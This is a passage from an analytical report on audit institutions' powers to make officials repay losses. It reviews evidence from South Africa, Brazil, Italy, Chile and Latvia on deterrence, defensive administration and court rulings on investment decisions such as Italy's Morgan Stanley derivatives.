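| Certificate of debt issued | 1 | 0.2% |

Of the 516 cases, 305 involved financial losses, which the office estimates at 10.23 billion rand. Most of the others involved harm to the public, mainly water pollution, or harm to the municipality itself, such as a failure to produce accounts. Fifteen of the municipal cases counted by 2023-24 involved lost investments, according to the Auditor-General of South Africa's *Strengthening Governance and Accountability to Drive Service Delivery and Economic Growth* (2026).

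The same presentation counts 292 cases in national and provincial government by 2023-24. The office has since resolved 140 of them and found 55 new ones, according to The Citizen's *AG states 88% of government expenditure under control of mismanaged departments*.

"Resolved" does not always mean the state got its money back. Umgeni Water Board, a public water supplier, paid 2.15 million rand in interest because it settled invoices late. The office closed the case after the board's accounting officer investigated and tightened the rules for approving payments.

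For municipalities, the office estimates that 1.69 billion rand, about a sixth of the estimated losses, has been recovered, is being recovered or was saved by timely action. For national and provincial bodies, SAnews' *Government urged to strengthen accountability* reports that 2.41 billion rand in losses was prevented or recovered.

Referrals have produced much less money so far. By September 2025 the office had referred 99 of 738 cases to law enforcement, according to Business Report (2025). The police were investigating 15 cases worth 429 million rand and had sent one, worth 19.7 million, to prosecutors. The Special Investigating Unit, a state agency that investigates corruption and sues to recover public money, needs a presidential proclamation before it can investigate. By May 2026 it had received 32 cases, finished eight and recovered just over 6.3 million rand, according to the Parliament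 of South Africa.

### Does the threat do the work?

Certificates of debt may be rare because officials fix problems to avoid them, or because the threat is weak and the office hesitates to use it. Supporters of the law can argue for the first explanation, which would mean the sanction is working. Mamogwe takes a similar view, and told the legislators that a certificate of debt "means the system has failed".

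Only cases in which money has been lost can end in a certificate of debt, so if fear of personal debt is driving the results, officials should respond better in those cases. The office's headline figure of 51% combines the 305 loss cases with the other 211, but the office could test this by comparing how many of each it has resolved, and how quickly.

Some of the clearest improvements have come where the office cannot issue a certificate of debt. The number of municipalities with a disclaimed audit opinion, meaning that the auditors could not find enough evidence to judge the accounts, fell from 35 in 2019-20 to eight in 2024-25. The share submitting accounts on time rose from 92% in 2021-22 to 98%. The office treats missing accounts and repeated disclaimers as harm to the institution rather than as financial losses, so it cannot make an official pay for them. It gives its irregularity process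 part of the credit for both improvements, but national and provincial governments also applied pressure and gave support. Officials may have feared the new powers without studying when they apply. Still, attention and help could explain the figures at least as well as the threat of personal debt.

The threat should also make officials respond as a certificate comes closer, but some do not. The Citizen's *These municipalities are drowning in debt, dysfunction and impunity, warns Agsa* describes a municipality that took months to answer a remedial notice and had not adequately carried out the recommendation. In its 2026 municipal report, the office concludes that the process is "not yet having the desired impact" in local government, and blames slow responses and the turnover of accounting officers, among other things.

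Turnover weakens the threat of sanctions because each new manager needs time to act. Kannaland, a small municipality in the Western Cape, has had four municipal managers since 2021, and problems with its water works that auditors identified in 2023 were still unresolved in June 2026. The Dullah Omar Institute reports that some municipalities deliberately rotate managers to avoid personal consequences, since an officer who leaves before a certificate is issued no longer has to carry out the remedial action. The regulations partly address this by allowing certificates against former accounting officers, but the office would still have to show which manager failed to comply, which is harder when managers change often.

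A working deterrent should eventually reduce the number of new irregularities too. Municipal spending that broke the rules came to 40.14 billion rand in 2024-25, up from an average of about 35 billion over the previous three years, not adjusted for inflation. This figure measures breaches rather than losses, so much of the money may have bought something useful. In March 2026 Maluleke said that the "culture of impunity" in national and provincial government was deepening (Paoli, in *State audit regressions show impunity culture worsening*). But the audits behind both findings cover a year that ended before the first certificate, when nobody had yet seen the threat carried out. The next few years will be a better test.

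The office's count of money saved cannot settle the question. It includes steps taken by accounting officers "on their own account", some of whom would probably have recovered the money anyway. The British audit office tries to allow for this by claiming only a share of a saving when others were already working on it. The South African total also combines cash recovered with expected recoveries and estimates of losses avoided. The 2023-24 municipal total was 1.32 billion rand, and the largest of these three categories was 709 million, so at most 54% of the total had already been recovered.

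A convincing test would compare similar public bodies that received the same audit findings but faced different penalties. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that a formal notice demanding an answer gets many officials to act. The Basic Education case is an example, but it doesn't show whether the department acted because it feared a certificate of debt or simply because it had to explain a missing 21.6 million rand in writing.

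### Latvia's version

Latvia's audit office gained its power to order repayment four months after South Africa's did. It has recovered roughly 110,000 euros, about half the sum demanded in the single South African certificate.

The Latvian office must prove malicious intent or gross negligence in the original conduct, while South Africa's Auditor-General only has to show that the officer received a binding order and did not carry it out. The South African standard is easier to meet and fairer to officials who make honest mistakes, since they get several chances to correct them. It also gives officials less reason to fear signing a useful contract.

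Because reports come before sanctions, a South African official can let a loss grow for two years or more before facing a personal debt, and the order to recover the loss does little good if the money has gone by then.

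## What studies show about corruption, waste and fear of signing

Brazil offers better evidence than South Africa on the effect of audits, because for more than a decade its federal government drew lots to decide which municipalities to audit. Because the selection was random, later differences between audited and unaudited municipalities are probably due to the audits.

### Random audits of Brazilian municipalities

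In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2017), Avis, Ferraz and Finan used this lottery to measure how an audit affects later corruption. The programme carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities from 2003 to February 2015. In each municipality drawn, 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks checking how federal money had been spent, whether construction projects existed and whether services had reached people. Their agency published the reports online and sent them to the police, prosecutors, courts and local councillors.

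Researchers can't count corrupt acts in a place that auditors have never visited. The three economists therefore compared municipalities facing their first audit with others in the same lottery that had been audited before. Their main sample covers the 17 lotteries from July 2006 to March 2013. They measured corruption by the number of irregularities that the auditors classed as moderate or severe. In one such case, a municipality received money for school lunches, but one school went without them for a year.

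Municipalities with an earlier audit had 7.9% fewer corrupt acts. The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal transfers, and a sample of audit reports suggested that about 30% of the audited money had been diverted. On these figures, an audit saved about 355,000 reais per municipality per year. This estimate assumes that the amount diverted fell by the same proportion as the number of corrupt acts, which a count of those acts cannot confirm.

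The audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, which here means procedural faults such as badly completed forms or poorly stored food. The result therefore provides little evidence about larger errors of judgment.

Audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities, but only where people could hear about the audits. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television. Including these effects raises the estimated saving to about 567,000 reais.

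The economists found no sign that previously audited mayors had learned to hide corruption better by switching to other kinds of fraud or moving spending into sectors where it is harder to detect. But some of the problem may have moved elsewhere. U4's *A knowledge gap*, a research review from a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, describes a 2019 study by Lichand and Fernandes in which audits reduced local spending and suppliers took their business to other municipalities.

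### Fear of the courts and fear of the voters

When auditors expose a corrupt mayor, the mayor may lose the next election or face the police and the courts. Avis and colleagues used Brazil's term limit to separate these two risks. First-term mayors face both, while second-term mayors cannot run again for the same post.

Corruption was 12.7% lower where the mayor had already been audited once in the same term, with no election in between, than in places without an earlier audit. The effect did not differ significantly between first-term and second-term mayors, which suggests that fear of voters was not the main reason for it.

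They then built a mathematical model of the mayor's choice. In simplified notation, let *e* be the effort a mayor puts into extracting money. The chance of legal action is π × *e*, where π is higher if the mayor thinks an audit is likely. The penalty is *k*₀ + *k*₁ × *e*, so it grows with the offence. A second-term mayor chooses *e* to make the gain minus the expected penalty as large as possible:

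*e* − π*e*(*k*₀ + *k*₁*e*)

The best choice for the mayor is

*e*\* = (1 − π*k*₀) / (2π*k*₁)

which falls as π or either part of the penalty rises. For a first-term mayor, a further term for the risk of losing the election lowers *e*\* again. Mayors don't know how many lotteries the government will hold, so in the model they revise their estimate of the risk whenever they see an audit at home or, through local media, next door.

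After fitting the model to the data, the economists removed one effect at a time. Audits reduced corruption by 13.8% because mayors feared legal action and by 5.3% because they feared voters. Replacing bad mayors with better ones contributed less than 0.1%. Fear of legal action therefore accounted for about 72% of the total reduction.

An audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by 20%, and by 35% in municipalities with their own judicial district. The number of mayors convicted of misconduct rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009.

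The 72% estimate is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how mayors learn, and the simpler comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a much larger role for elections. The "legal" share also includes damage to a mayor's reputation outside elections. A conviction bars a mayor from public office for at least five years, so some of the fear of courts is fear of losing a political career.

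In 2008, Ferraz and Finan found that when an audit came out before an election, voters rewarded honest mayors and punished corrupt ones. This effect hardly shows in the later estimate because few mayors in that sample had been re-elected after an audit. Among those few, better selection by voters reduced corruption by 2.4%. Elections may also give only temporary protection. A study of Puerto Rico cited by Avis and colleagues found that audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect had faded by later audits.

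In the model, raising the penalty by 10% reduces corruption by nearly 10%, about as much as doubling the chance of an audit does for second-term mayors. But the result for penalties comes largely from the model's formula. Because *e*\* is inversely proportional to *k*₁, raising *k*₁ by 10% has to lower *e*\* by about 9%, regardless of how real mayors would respond.

The evidence for more frequent audits is firmer. In May 2009 the Brazilian agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, in a year's time. Zamboni and Litschig found that this warning reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

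### What the Brazilian audits cannot show

The auditors in these studies worked for the Controladoria-Geral da União, the federal government's internal control agency. It belongs to the executive and is not a court of accounts. It could find that a mayor had stolen money, but punishment was up to police, prosecutors and judges.

These results support the idea that audits deter more when somebody can punish, but not that the auditor should be the one to do it. An office that can only report might achieve as much if prosecutors act on its reports. The lottery also matters, because it meant that no Brazilian mayor could feel safe from an audit. The British audit office and the French court mostly choose their own subjects, so a well-behaved official may feel safe from them.

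The kind of waste also differs between countries. About 74% of the irregularities that the Brazilian auditors found involved corruption. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti estimated in 2009 that more than 80% of waste in Italian public procurement was "passive", meaning that the official gained nothing from it. A threat of punishment that deters theft may do little to stop an official from overpaying for paper out of habit, or a fund manager from honestly misjudging a company.

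### Comparing audit models across countries

No country has both kinds of supreme audit institution at national level, so some researchers have compared countries. In *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, Blume and Voigt (2011) used data on up to 40 countries to test whether the auditor's independence, mandate, implementation record or organisational model affected fiscal policy, productivity, or the effectiveness and honesty of government. They found no clear effect, except that people perceived more corruption in countries with a court of accounts.

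A newer comparison, *Auditing ethics and corruption* (2022), supports the same conclusion. It covers members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development from 2015 to 2019 and divides their audit institutions into courts and offices of the Anglo-Saxon type. The countries with Anglo-Saxon offices scored better.

Blume and Voigt's comparison doesn't show that courts of accounts cause corruption. If about a quarter of their countries had such a court, as among INTOSAI's members, the comparison rests on some ten courts. Countries with these courts mostly share French, Spanish or Portuguese legal traditions, and differ from Britain and Scandinavia in many ways besides their auditors. A country with more corruption may also have more reason to keep a court that can punish it. A court's public hearings may also make people more aware of corruption that would otherwise stay hidden.

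A study that separates courts of accounts from all other audit institutions also has a classification problem, because it groups the auditors of Thailand, South Africa and Latvia, who can punish people, with auditors who cannot. At most, these comparisons show that a court of accounts does not guarantee honest government.

### When politicians choose the judges

The effects of a power to punish also depend on who holds it. Brazil's states have their own audit courts, which examine the accounts of every municipality each year. A court can approve the accounts or recommend that the municipal legislature reject them, and it can fine the mayor or order repayment.

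Each court has seven members. The state legislature picks four and the governor one, with few restrictions. The governor also picks two career officials, each from a list of three that the court draws up. When a seat is empty or a member is away, a career auditor not chosen by politicians fills in. Critics have long complained that the seats are rewards for retiring politicians. A 2014 report by Transparency Brazil, a campaign group, found that 60% of members had held elected office and another 17% were relatives of politicians.

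The courts assign cases to members by lot, so researchers can compare how different members treat similar mayors. *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira, 2016) covers 22,542 cases from six states between 2000 and 2009. The member in charge of a case largely determines the result. In the four states where the researchers could check, the full court disagreed with that member in fewer than 9% of cases, and in one state in fewer than 1%.

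On average the courts rejected about 25% of accounts. The table shows how the chance of rejection depended on who handled the case.

| Member in charge of the case | Compared with | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | Career officials of both kinds | 2.3 percentage points lower |
| Political appointee chosen by the mayor's party | Political appointee chosen by another party | 4 points lower |
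| Career official chosen by the governor | Career substitute | 3.4 points lower |
| Political appointee | Career substitute | 4.6 points lower |
| Political appointee chosen by the mayor's party | Career substitute | 9.3 points lower |

The average gap in leniency between former politicians and career officials is small, but the party gap is harder to excuse. A former politician might be lenient because he knows how hard it is to run a small town, but that sympathy should help mayors of every party equally. The courts assign cases at random, so the mayors whose cases went to a friendly member had not, on average, kept better accounts than other mayors.

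More surprisingly, career officials were about as lenient as politicians once a governor had chosen them, even from a list of three. Governors seem to have picked lenient candidates. Substitutes who later won a permanent seat had rejected 37% of the accounts they handled, compared with 45% for those who never won one. These are raw averages for eight and 27 people, so they are only suggestive. The estimates for substitutes also come from just three of the six states.

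Career officials were 8 percentage points more likely than politicians to reject a mayor's accounts in courts whose political members came from a wide mix of parties. Courts with less of a mix showed no difference, perhaps because strict officials there had reason to fear a united group of colleagues.

Hidalgo and colleagues measured how often members reject accounts, not whether the rejections were justified, so a high rejection rate may reflect pedantry as well as independence. The stakes have risen since their data end. A 2010 law bars politicians from elected office for eight years if a state or federal audit court rejects their accounts, so a mayor's career may now depend on which member is drawn to judge the case. The study did not cover the federal tribunal, but Congress chooses most of that tribunal's members under similar rules.

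### A simple model of signing

Even an unbiased court can do harm if honest officials become afraid to make decisions. Suppose an official has to decide whether to approve a contract. Let *b* be the personal benefit of signing, such as praise from a superior or one less file on the desk. Let *p* be the chance that a court later holds the official liable, and *s* what that would cost the official personally. A self-interested official signs only if

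*b* > *p* × *s*

Suppose an official would gain 500 euros from signing a contract but faces a 1% chance of liability that would cost them 140,000 euros, or two years' pay for someone on 70,000. The expected cost of signing is 1,400 euros, so the official refuses. They would still refuse if the contract saved the public 5 million euros, because the formula does not include the public's gain.

The example also shows why Italy's new limit on repayment may not be enough by itself. If the official would previously have owed 1 million euros, a limit of 140,000 euros reduces the expected cost from 10,000 euros to 1,400, but the official still refuses to sign. At that limit, the official would sign only if the chance of liability fell below about 0.36%.

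Refusing can be risky too. Let *q* be the chance that a court holds the official liable for doing nothing, and *t* the personal cost. The official then signs if

*b* + *q* × *t* > *p* × *s*

Normally *q* is tiny, because the loss from a contract nobody signed is hard to measure and even harder to blame on anyone, whereas a bad contract can be traced to whoever signed it.

Italy tried to reverse this in July 2020, during the pandemic, with a temporary liability shield, the *scudo erariale*. Officials no longer had to repay losses from grossly negligent acts, but they remained liable for grossly negligent inaction and intentional harm. Parliament repeatedly extended the measure, eventually to the end of 2025.

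In the table, the chance of liability for inaction is 0.1% and the cost is again 140,000 euros.

| Situation | Personal benefit of signing | Expected cost of signing | Expected cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 500 | 1,400 | 140 | Refuse |
| Shield | 500 | 0 | 140 | Sign |
| Shield, with no personal benefit | 0 | 0 | 140 | Sign |

The shield made signing safer than not signing for officials who were unsure what to do, but it protected careless officials equally. Someone who approved an overpriced contract to save work owed nothing unless a prosecutor could prove intent. The distinction between acts and omissions is also open to argument, since signing a contract without checking the price involves both.

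The shield treated careful and careless officials alike, but a court can distinguish between them. If it holds careful officials liable in 0.1% of cases and careless ones in 3%, with 140,000 euros at stake, their expected costs are 140 and 4,200 euros. A careful official would still sign for a benefit of 500 euros, while a careless one would have good reason to take more care. In this example, distinguishing between them does more good than lowering the penalty would. Italy's new definition of gross negligence should help if courts apply it predictably.

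In the imagined AI fund, the software has nothing to lose, so the formula applies only to the people around it. If the board had to sign all 2.5 million orders a year, even a one-in-100,000 chance of liability per order would mean about 25 cases a year, which no sensible board member would accept.

### What Italian insurance and tenders reveal

Surveys suggest that fear of signing is common. *L'amministrazione si difende* (Battini and Decarolis, 2019) cites a 2017 poll of nearly 1,500 Italian public employees. Most said that defensive administration, the habit of protecting oneself rather than serving the public, was a real problem that had grown over the previous five years. Because officials have an interest in saying that the rules frighten them, Battini and Decarolis looked for evidence in how officials act.

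The researchers began with insurance against claims for losses to the treasury. Since 2008, Italian public bodies had not been allowed to pay for this cover, so officials who wanted it had to buy it themselves. The researchers collected 39,568 offers from a price-comparison website, covering every combination of job and policy terms. The median premium was about 300 euros a year. Policies cost around 400 euros for managers and directors and around 250 for other staff.

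Battini and Decarolis take the existence of this market as proof that officials feel at risk. That inference is reasonable, although they had data only on the policies insurers offered, not on how many officials bought one.

The low premiums suggest that the risk is small. An insurer that charged 300 euros and expected to pay 140,000 per claim would break even, ignoring its own costs, if about 0.2% of its customers had a claim each year. That rate covers all of an official's decisions in the year, so the risk from any one signature must be lower still. Even at 0.2%, the expected cost in the signing model is about 300 euros, so the official signs. Raising the maximum payout twentyfold, from 250,000 euros to 5 million, only about doubled the median premium, so insurers evidently expected few very large awards.

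Officials may still have reason to be afraid, because some insurance policies don't pay for a lawyer and none can make up for the years a case takes. In a sample of about 70 judgments on public contracts, the first ruling came an average of 13 years after the contract.

In Genoa, fear of personal liability delayed flood works on the Bisagno, a stream, for about three years. A losing bidder had challenged the award of the contract. The administrative court expressly allowed the works to continue, but the commissioner in charge stopped them until the final judgment. If the bidder had eventually won damages, the commissioner might have been personally liable for the cost.

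To find out whether such delays are common, Battini and Decarolis studied public works projects. They measured the time between the end of the design phase and the start of the tender, when officials can stall by asking for one more opinion. Across 16,537 projects, this gap exceeded its planned length by an average of 200%, making it three times as long as planned.

They then tested whether projects were slower where the regional sections of the Corte dei conti issued more judgments. A region with many projects may have both more court cases and more delays, so they used changes in the courts' administrative staffing from 2012 to 2017 to isolate the effect of the judgments. Staffing affects how many cases a court can handle but should have no direct effect on building projects.

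One additional judgment increased the measure of delay by 1%. For a planned gap of 100 days that had stretched to 300, this increase would add about two days to the 200-day overrun. The paper describes the effect as small but economically important, since public procurement makes up about 15% of the Italian economy.

This is the best evidence here that liability slows officials down, but the authors had to discard nearly four-fifths of the projects in the database, mostly because dates were missing or impossible. A court section with more staff may also audit more, so some of the delay could come from closer checks rather than fear of paying.

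Officials fear criminal investigation as well as the Corte dei conti. Among almost 46,000 Italian officials responsible for contracts, police reports named about 6% for possible abuse of office, a vaguely defined crime, but only 1% for bribery, extortion or embezzlement.

Germany is a useful comparison because its audit office cannot punish anyone. Battini and Decarolis cite a 2018 survey of 950 managers in a German public administration, in which about a quarter of the managers' most important decisions had been defensive. Eighty per cent admitted to making at least one defensive decision in the previous year. The German researchers attributed this mostly to teams that look for a culprit when something fails. Removing an auditor's power to punish will therefore not end fear of signing where people expect their bosses to blame them.

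None of the studies cited here measures the effect of the shield. That effect would be hard to isolate because the shield protected every official in the country at once. The same 2020 decree also narrowed the crime of abuse of office, which Parliament abolished in 2024, and officials were under pressure to meet the deadlines of the EU-funded recovery plan. One possible test is whether delays fell most where the regional court had been most active before 2020, as they should have if fear of liability had caused them.

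### How audits changed procurement in Chile

Officials who fear an audit can also look for a less risky way of doing the same thing. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) studied this in Chilean public purchasing using a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. These cases are otherwise much alike, so a jump at the cut-off is probably due to the audits.

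According to the Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?*, a summary of this research, public bodies moved from auctions towards direct contracts after an audit, the opposite of what the procurement rules were meant to achieve. Fewer suppliers competed for their contracts, and small firms, local firms and those that already held a contract became more likely to win.

The auditors discouraged auctions unintentionally. An auction involves more steps than a direct contract, so there is more to check. Auctions underwent more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and the auditors found twice as many infractions in them. Procurement officers told the researchers that the consequences of an infraction were severe.

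The signing model can include this by giving each procedure its own risk. If the chance of liability is 0.2% for a direct contract and 0.4% for an auction, and 140,000 euros are at stake, the expected costs are 280 and 560 euros. An official with 500 euros to gain will sign the direct contract rather than hold the auction, even though the auction would be better for the public.

In Italy, the safe option was a tender decided mechanically by price, with unusually low bids thrown out. Officials who relied more on these tenders were about 3% less likely to be reported for abuse of office. The method leaves officials almost no discretion, but earlier research had found it inefficient and open to collusion between bidders. The safer procedure had more rules in Italy and fewer in Chile, but in both countries it gave an investigator less to object to and could leave the public with a worse deal.

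Better audit methods could reduce this distortion without weakening penalties. Auditors could judge infractions as a share of the steps they check, or examine direct contracts more closely, starting with why there was no auction.

### Is fear of signing an excuse?

Some Italian critics, including Vito Tenore, a judge at the Corte dei conti, see talk of a fear of signing as a cover for impunity. A good deal of evidence supports them. Officials pay nothing for ordinary mistakes, and insurance is cheap. According to Battini and Decarolis, the state recovered only about 12% of what the court awarded. An official who delays a useful project over so small a risk is putting their own comfort before their duty to the public.

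Battini and Decarolis agree with much of this, although they favour limits on liability. They describe defensive administration as a vice, not an understandable response to unfair rules. They argue that corrupt officials profit at the public's expense, while defensive officials give up a public benefit to avoid personal risk. They also complain that Italy hardly ever punishes poor results, with only a handful of state managers removed for them in more than twenty years.

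Officials have some reason to fear signing, even though the critics are right that the risk is small. An official who loses nothing by refusing is better off refusing, even if the danger is remote. The low recovery rate is also less reassuring than it sounds, since an official can lose a house and still repay only a fraction of the debt.

These studies support making liability more predictable, but offer only weak support for abolishing it. One more judgment adds about two days to a long delay, which is a small drawback if judgments also prevent theft and gross carelessness. None of the studies measured that benefit for Italy. A more promising approach is to make inaction riskier, as the shield did, but keep liability for careless acts. Italy's new fines for late recovery-plan procedures are a small step in this direction.

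### The effect of the power to punish

None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of giving an auditor the power to punish. Brazil chose whom to audit by lottery, but every mayor faced the same police and courts. The state audit courts assigned cases to members at random, but every member had the same powers. The Italian study compares the effects of more and fewer judgments by a court that could always make officials pay.

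The 2019 reforms in South Africa and Latvia look more promising as tests, because they gave new powers to existing audit offices. But the pandemic disrupted public spending within a year, and both laws applied nationwide from the start, so there were no similar officials outside them to use as a comparison group. France's 2023 reform also lacks a comparison group, and it changed the offences, penalties and courts all at once.

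To measure the effects of a new sanction, a government could introduce it in stages and draw lots to decide which public bodies come first. Before the rest joined, researchers could compare losses, delays and what officials tell their auditors in bodies with and without the sanction. Brazil drew lots to decide where to audit for more than a decade, which shows that a country can sustain this kind of selection.

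## Investment decisions that audit bodies have judged

A sanction can deter waste and still be unfair if the court cannot tell a careless decision from an unlucky one. This is especially hard with investments, because profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether the decision was sensible. Audit bodies in Italy, Brazil and the United Kingdom have had to judge large financial decisions that looked bad afterwards.

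### A good investment that loses money

Suppose a fund can make an investment with a 60% chance of gaining 100 million euros and a 40% chance of losing 80 million. Its expected gain, in millions of euros, is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28

A fund that can afford the loss should normally accept these odds, yet it will lose money four times in ten.

If the odds are reversed, so that the chance of a gain is only 40%, the expected loss is 8 million euros and a careful manager would refuse the investment. If officials make 100 investments of each kind, about 40 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones will lose money. A prosecutor who charges everyone who made a loss will accuse about 40 people who chose correctly and miss about 40 who chose badly but were lucky.

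A court can judge a manager more reliably from a longer record. A manager who makes 100 independent investments of the good kind has about a 0.1% chance of losing money overall, while one who makes 100 of the bad kind has about an 18% chance of making a profit overall. But a fund's investments are rarely independent, since a market crash hits most of them at once.

Most court cases concern one or a few decisions, so the judges have to reconstruct how the odds looked at the time. Lawyers call this judging *ex ante*, as opposed to *ex post*, with knowledge of the result.

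### Italy's contracts with Morgan Stanley

In January 1995 the Italian state signed a framework agreement with the American bank Morgan Stanley for trading derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a currency. A clause that favoured only the bank allowed it to act if the amount Italy would owe on these contracts rose above a limit, which varied with Italy's credit rating. The bank could then demand that Italy reduce the amount, and could close every contract if Italy failed to do so within five working days.

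The Corte dei conti's *Sent. n.346/2018* (2018) records the prosecutors' claims that Italy had been over the limit since at least 2000 and that the two sides had never signed a planned agreement on collateral, the security that one party gives the other against default.

The bank invoked the clause in late 2011, during the euro-area debt crisis. Four of its 19 contracts with Italy were then worth more than 2 billion euros to the bank. The Treasury looked for another bank to take them over but found none. After about a month of talks, it agreed to close the four contracts and restructure two others, for which it paid 3.1 billion euros.

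In 2004, the Treasury sold Morgan Stanley an option on an interest rate swap for 47 million euros. In such a swap, two parties exchange interest payments calculated on a notional sum that neither hands over. Under this one, the Treasury would pay a fixed 4.9% a year on 3 billion euros and receive a variable market rate, for 30 years. The option let the bank decide in August 2005 whether to start the swap, and it chose to start it.

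If the variable rate fell to 1.5%, for example, the Treasury would owe the bank a net 3.4% of 3 billion euros, or 102 million a year, more than twice what the Treasury received for the option. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Derivati, Corte Conti convoca Morgan Stanley e ex Tesoro*, which draws on La Repubblica, Morgan Stanley collected 1.3 billion euros from this arrangement, which prosecutors described as a bet.

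In June 2017 the prosecutors claimed 3.94 billion euros from the bank and four former Treasury officials. The officials were Maria Cannata, who had managed the public debt; Vincenzo La Via; and Domenico Siniscalco and Vittorio Grilli, who had also served as ministers. The prosecutors claimed nearly 1 billion euros from Cannata alone, according to Battini and Decarolis.

The prosecutors argued that selling such options was speculation, which the officials had no power to undertake. The seller can earn only the price of the option but can lose far more, because the buyer will use it only when interest rates make it profitable. The sale gave the Treasury no protection if rates rose before the option's date, and exposed it to a new risk if they fell.

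This argument does not depend on how rates moved later, but it is incomplete. Once the bank had started the swap, the Treasury was protected against higher rates for 30 years, which it had said it wanted. The prosecutors had a better argument in the one-sided closure clause, because anyone could have read it in 1995. Officials who knew that Italy was already over the limit also had reason to renegotiate the clause before signing more contracts.

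The size of the loss is weaker evidence because it reflects a collapse in interest rates that few people expected. Most of the 3.1 billion euros the Treasury paid to close the contracts replaced payments it would otherwise have owed in later years. Euro interest rates kept falling for most of the next decade, so keeping the contracts might have cost even more. Hindsight could therefore be used to blame the officials for signing the contracts or to praise them for getting out.

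### How far judges may review a discretionary choice

Italian law bars the Corte dei conti from reviewing the merits of a discretionary choice. The judges cannot impose liability for a loss just because they would have chosen differently. The outcome of the Morgan Stanley case depended on how far this rule limits what they can review.

The regional court for Lazio ruled on 15 June 2018 that it lacked jurisdiction over the claim. FIRSTonline's *Derivati, Corte Conti assolve ex ministri e vertici del Tesoro* incorrectly describes this as an acquittal. In the passage it quotes, the judges said they could check whether a choice was compatible with the public body's purposes. Once they found that it was, they could not examine how the administrator had carried it out.

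The appeal judges agreed on 7 March 2019. Parliament had restricted the use of derivatives by local authorities and later banned it, but had set no such limits for the state. The judges therefore considered that reviewing the Treasury's individual contracts would mean reviewing the country's economic policy.

The Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court on questions of jurisdiction, partly reversed this on 1 February 2021. It held that the decision to manage public debt with derivatives was beyond review, but that the Corte dei conti could examine how the officials had used their discretion, including the terms they accepted in particular contracts. The Corte dei conti could judge only whether their conduct was lawful, not whether it was wise.

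The claim against the officials could therefore go ahead. By then, more than nine years had passed since the Treasury agreed to close the contracts. No court had decided whether anyone was negligent, and the state had recovered nothing through the case.

All three courts held that Morgan Stanley was outside the jurisdiction of the Corte dei conti. That court has jurisdiction over an outside company only if the company becomes so much a part of the administration that it effectively replaces the administration's own assessments and decisions. The prosecutors had described the bank as an adviser to the Treasury and a specialist in its debt, but they had not shown that its advice was decisive. A complaint that the bank had withheld information or acted in bad faith was a contractual dispute for other courts.

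The Corte di Cassazione's ruling on the officials is more convincing than the two it replaced, under which an official could accept a ruinous clause without risking liability, so long as derivatives in general suited the Treasury's purposes. But the new line is hard to apply. Whether 47 million euros was a fair price for the option sounds like a question of business judgment, though a court could reasonably find gross negligence if a price was so low that no competent official would have agreed to it.

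### What the Basilicata officials did right

A smaller case applied the rule to officials' conduct. In 2006 the region of Basilicata, in southern Italy, had a variable-rate loan to pay for rebuilding after an earthquake. It signed swaps under which it paid banks a fixed rate and received a variable rate matching the loan's. Rates then fell sharply, and the region paid far more than the loan alone would have cost. Prosecutors alleged that the banks had hidden commissions in the fixed rate and that the swaps were unsuitable as protection. They blamed the banks for most of the loss and the officials for a small part.

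The regional court ruled on 20 January 2022, about 16 years after the contracts. It found that it had no jurisdiction over the banks, for much the same reasons as in the Morgan Stanley case, but it did judge the officials and cleared them. Danusso and Frustaci (2022), in *Contratti derivati e responsabilità erariale*, explain that judges may intervene if a discretionary choice was manifestly irrational, abnormal, illogical or inconsistent. The court found that this one was not:

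- The region faced a real danger from rising rates, which had been going up since 2005.
- The fixed rate was broadly in line with the market when the region signed.
- Before signing, the officials had asked for opinions from the economy ministry and the state's legal service.

The court attributed the later losses to the unforeseeable fall in rates after the financial crises of 2008 and 2011. It held that only what could be known at the time of the decision counted.

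Danusso had represented Morgan Stanley in the state case, and the article warmly welcomes the ruling. It also says that the Corte di Cassazione confirmed the earlier decisions about the Treasury's contracts, which is true only of the part about the bank. But the reasons it reports for clearing the officials are specific and persuasive. The opinions alone would have been weak evidence of care, since a cautious official can collect them just for self-protection, but the court also considered the danger the region faced and the price it paid.

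Being cleared after such a long wait was only a partial success for the officials. Battini and Decarolis warn that claims as large as the one against Cannata are bound to affect other managers who make decisions about large sums. They add that the claim gave Cannata no credit for the good results of her roughly twenty years in charge, when the average life of the public debt grew much longer, making the debt safer. Under the limit in force since January 2026, a negligent official in Cannata's position could owe at most twice her annual pay.

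The same reform may make honest misjudgments easier to defend. Pignataro (2026), in *La legge n. 1 del 2026 e i ridisegnati confini*, reads it as an attempt to make courts allow for normal errors in complicated decisions. He considers inaction a greater danger to the system than such errors. His broadly favourable view of the reform fits investment well, where doing nothing also has a cost. If Basilicata had not signed the swaps and rates had kept rising, its taxpayers would have lost money too.

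### Petrobras and the Pasadena refinery

Brazil's tribunal has gone further in judging whether an investment made business sense. In 2006 Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, bought half of a refinery in Pasadena, Texas, from the Belgian company Astra Oil for 360 million dollars. BNamericas' *Brazilian court seizes Rousseff assets over Petrobras refinery deal* reports that this was about eight times what Astra had paid for the refinery a year earlier. The comparison proves little by itself, however bad it looks, because Astra may have bought cheaply.

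The contract also required Petrobras to buy the other half if the partners disagreed, which they did in 2008. The Citizen's *Petrobras execs get huge fine in refinery buy case* puts the total cost at $1.2 billion. Dilma Rousseff, later Brazil's president, chaired the Petrobras board when it approved the first purchase. She said in 2014 that the summary the board received had left out the buyout clause.

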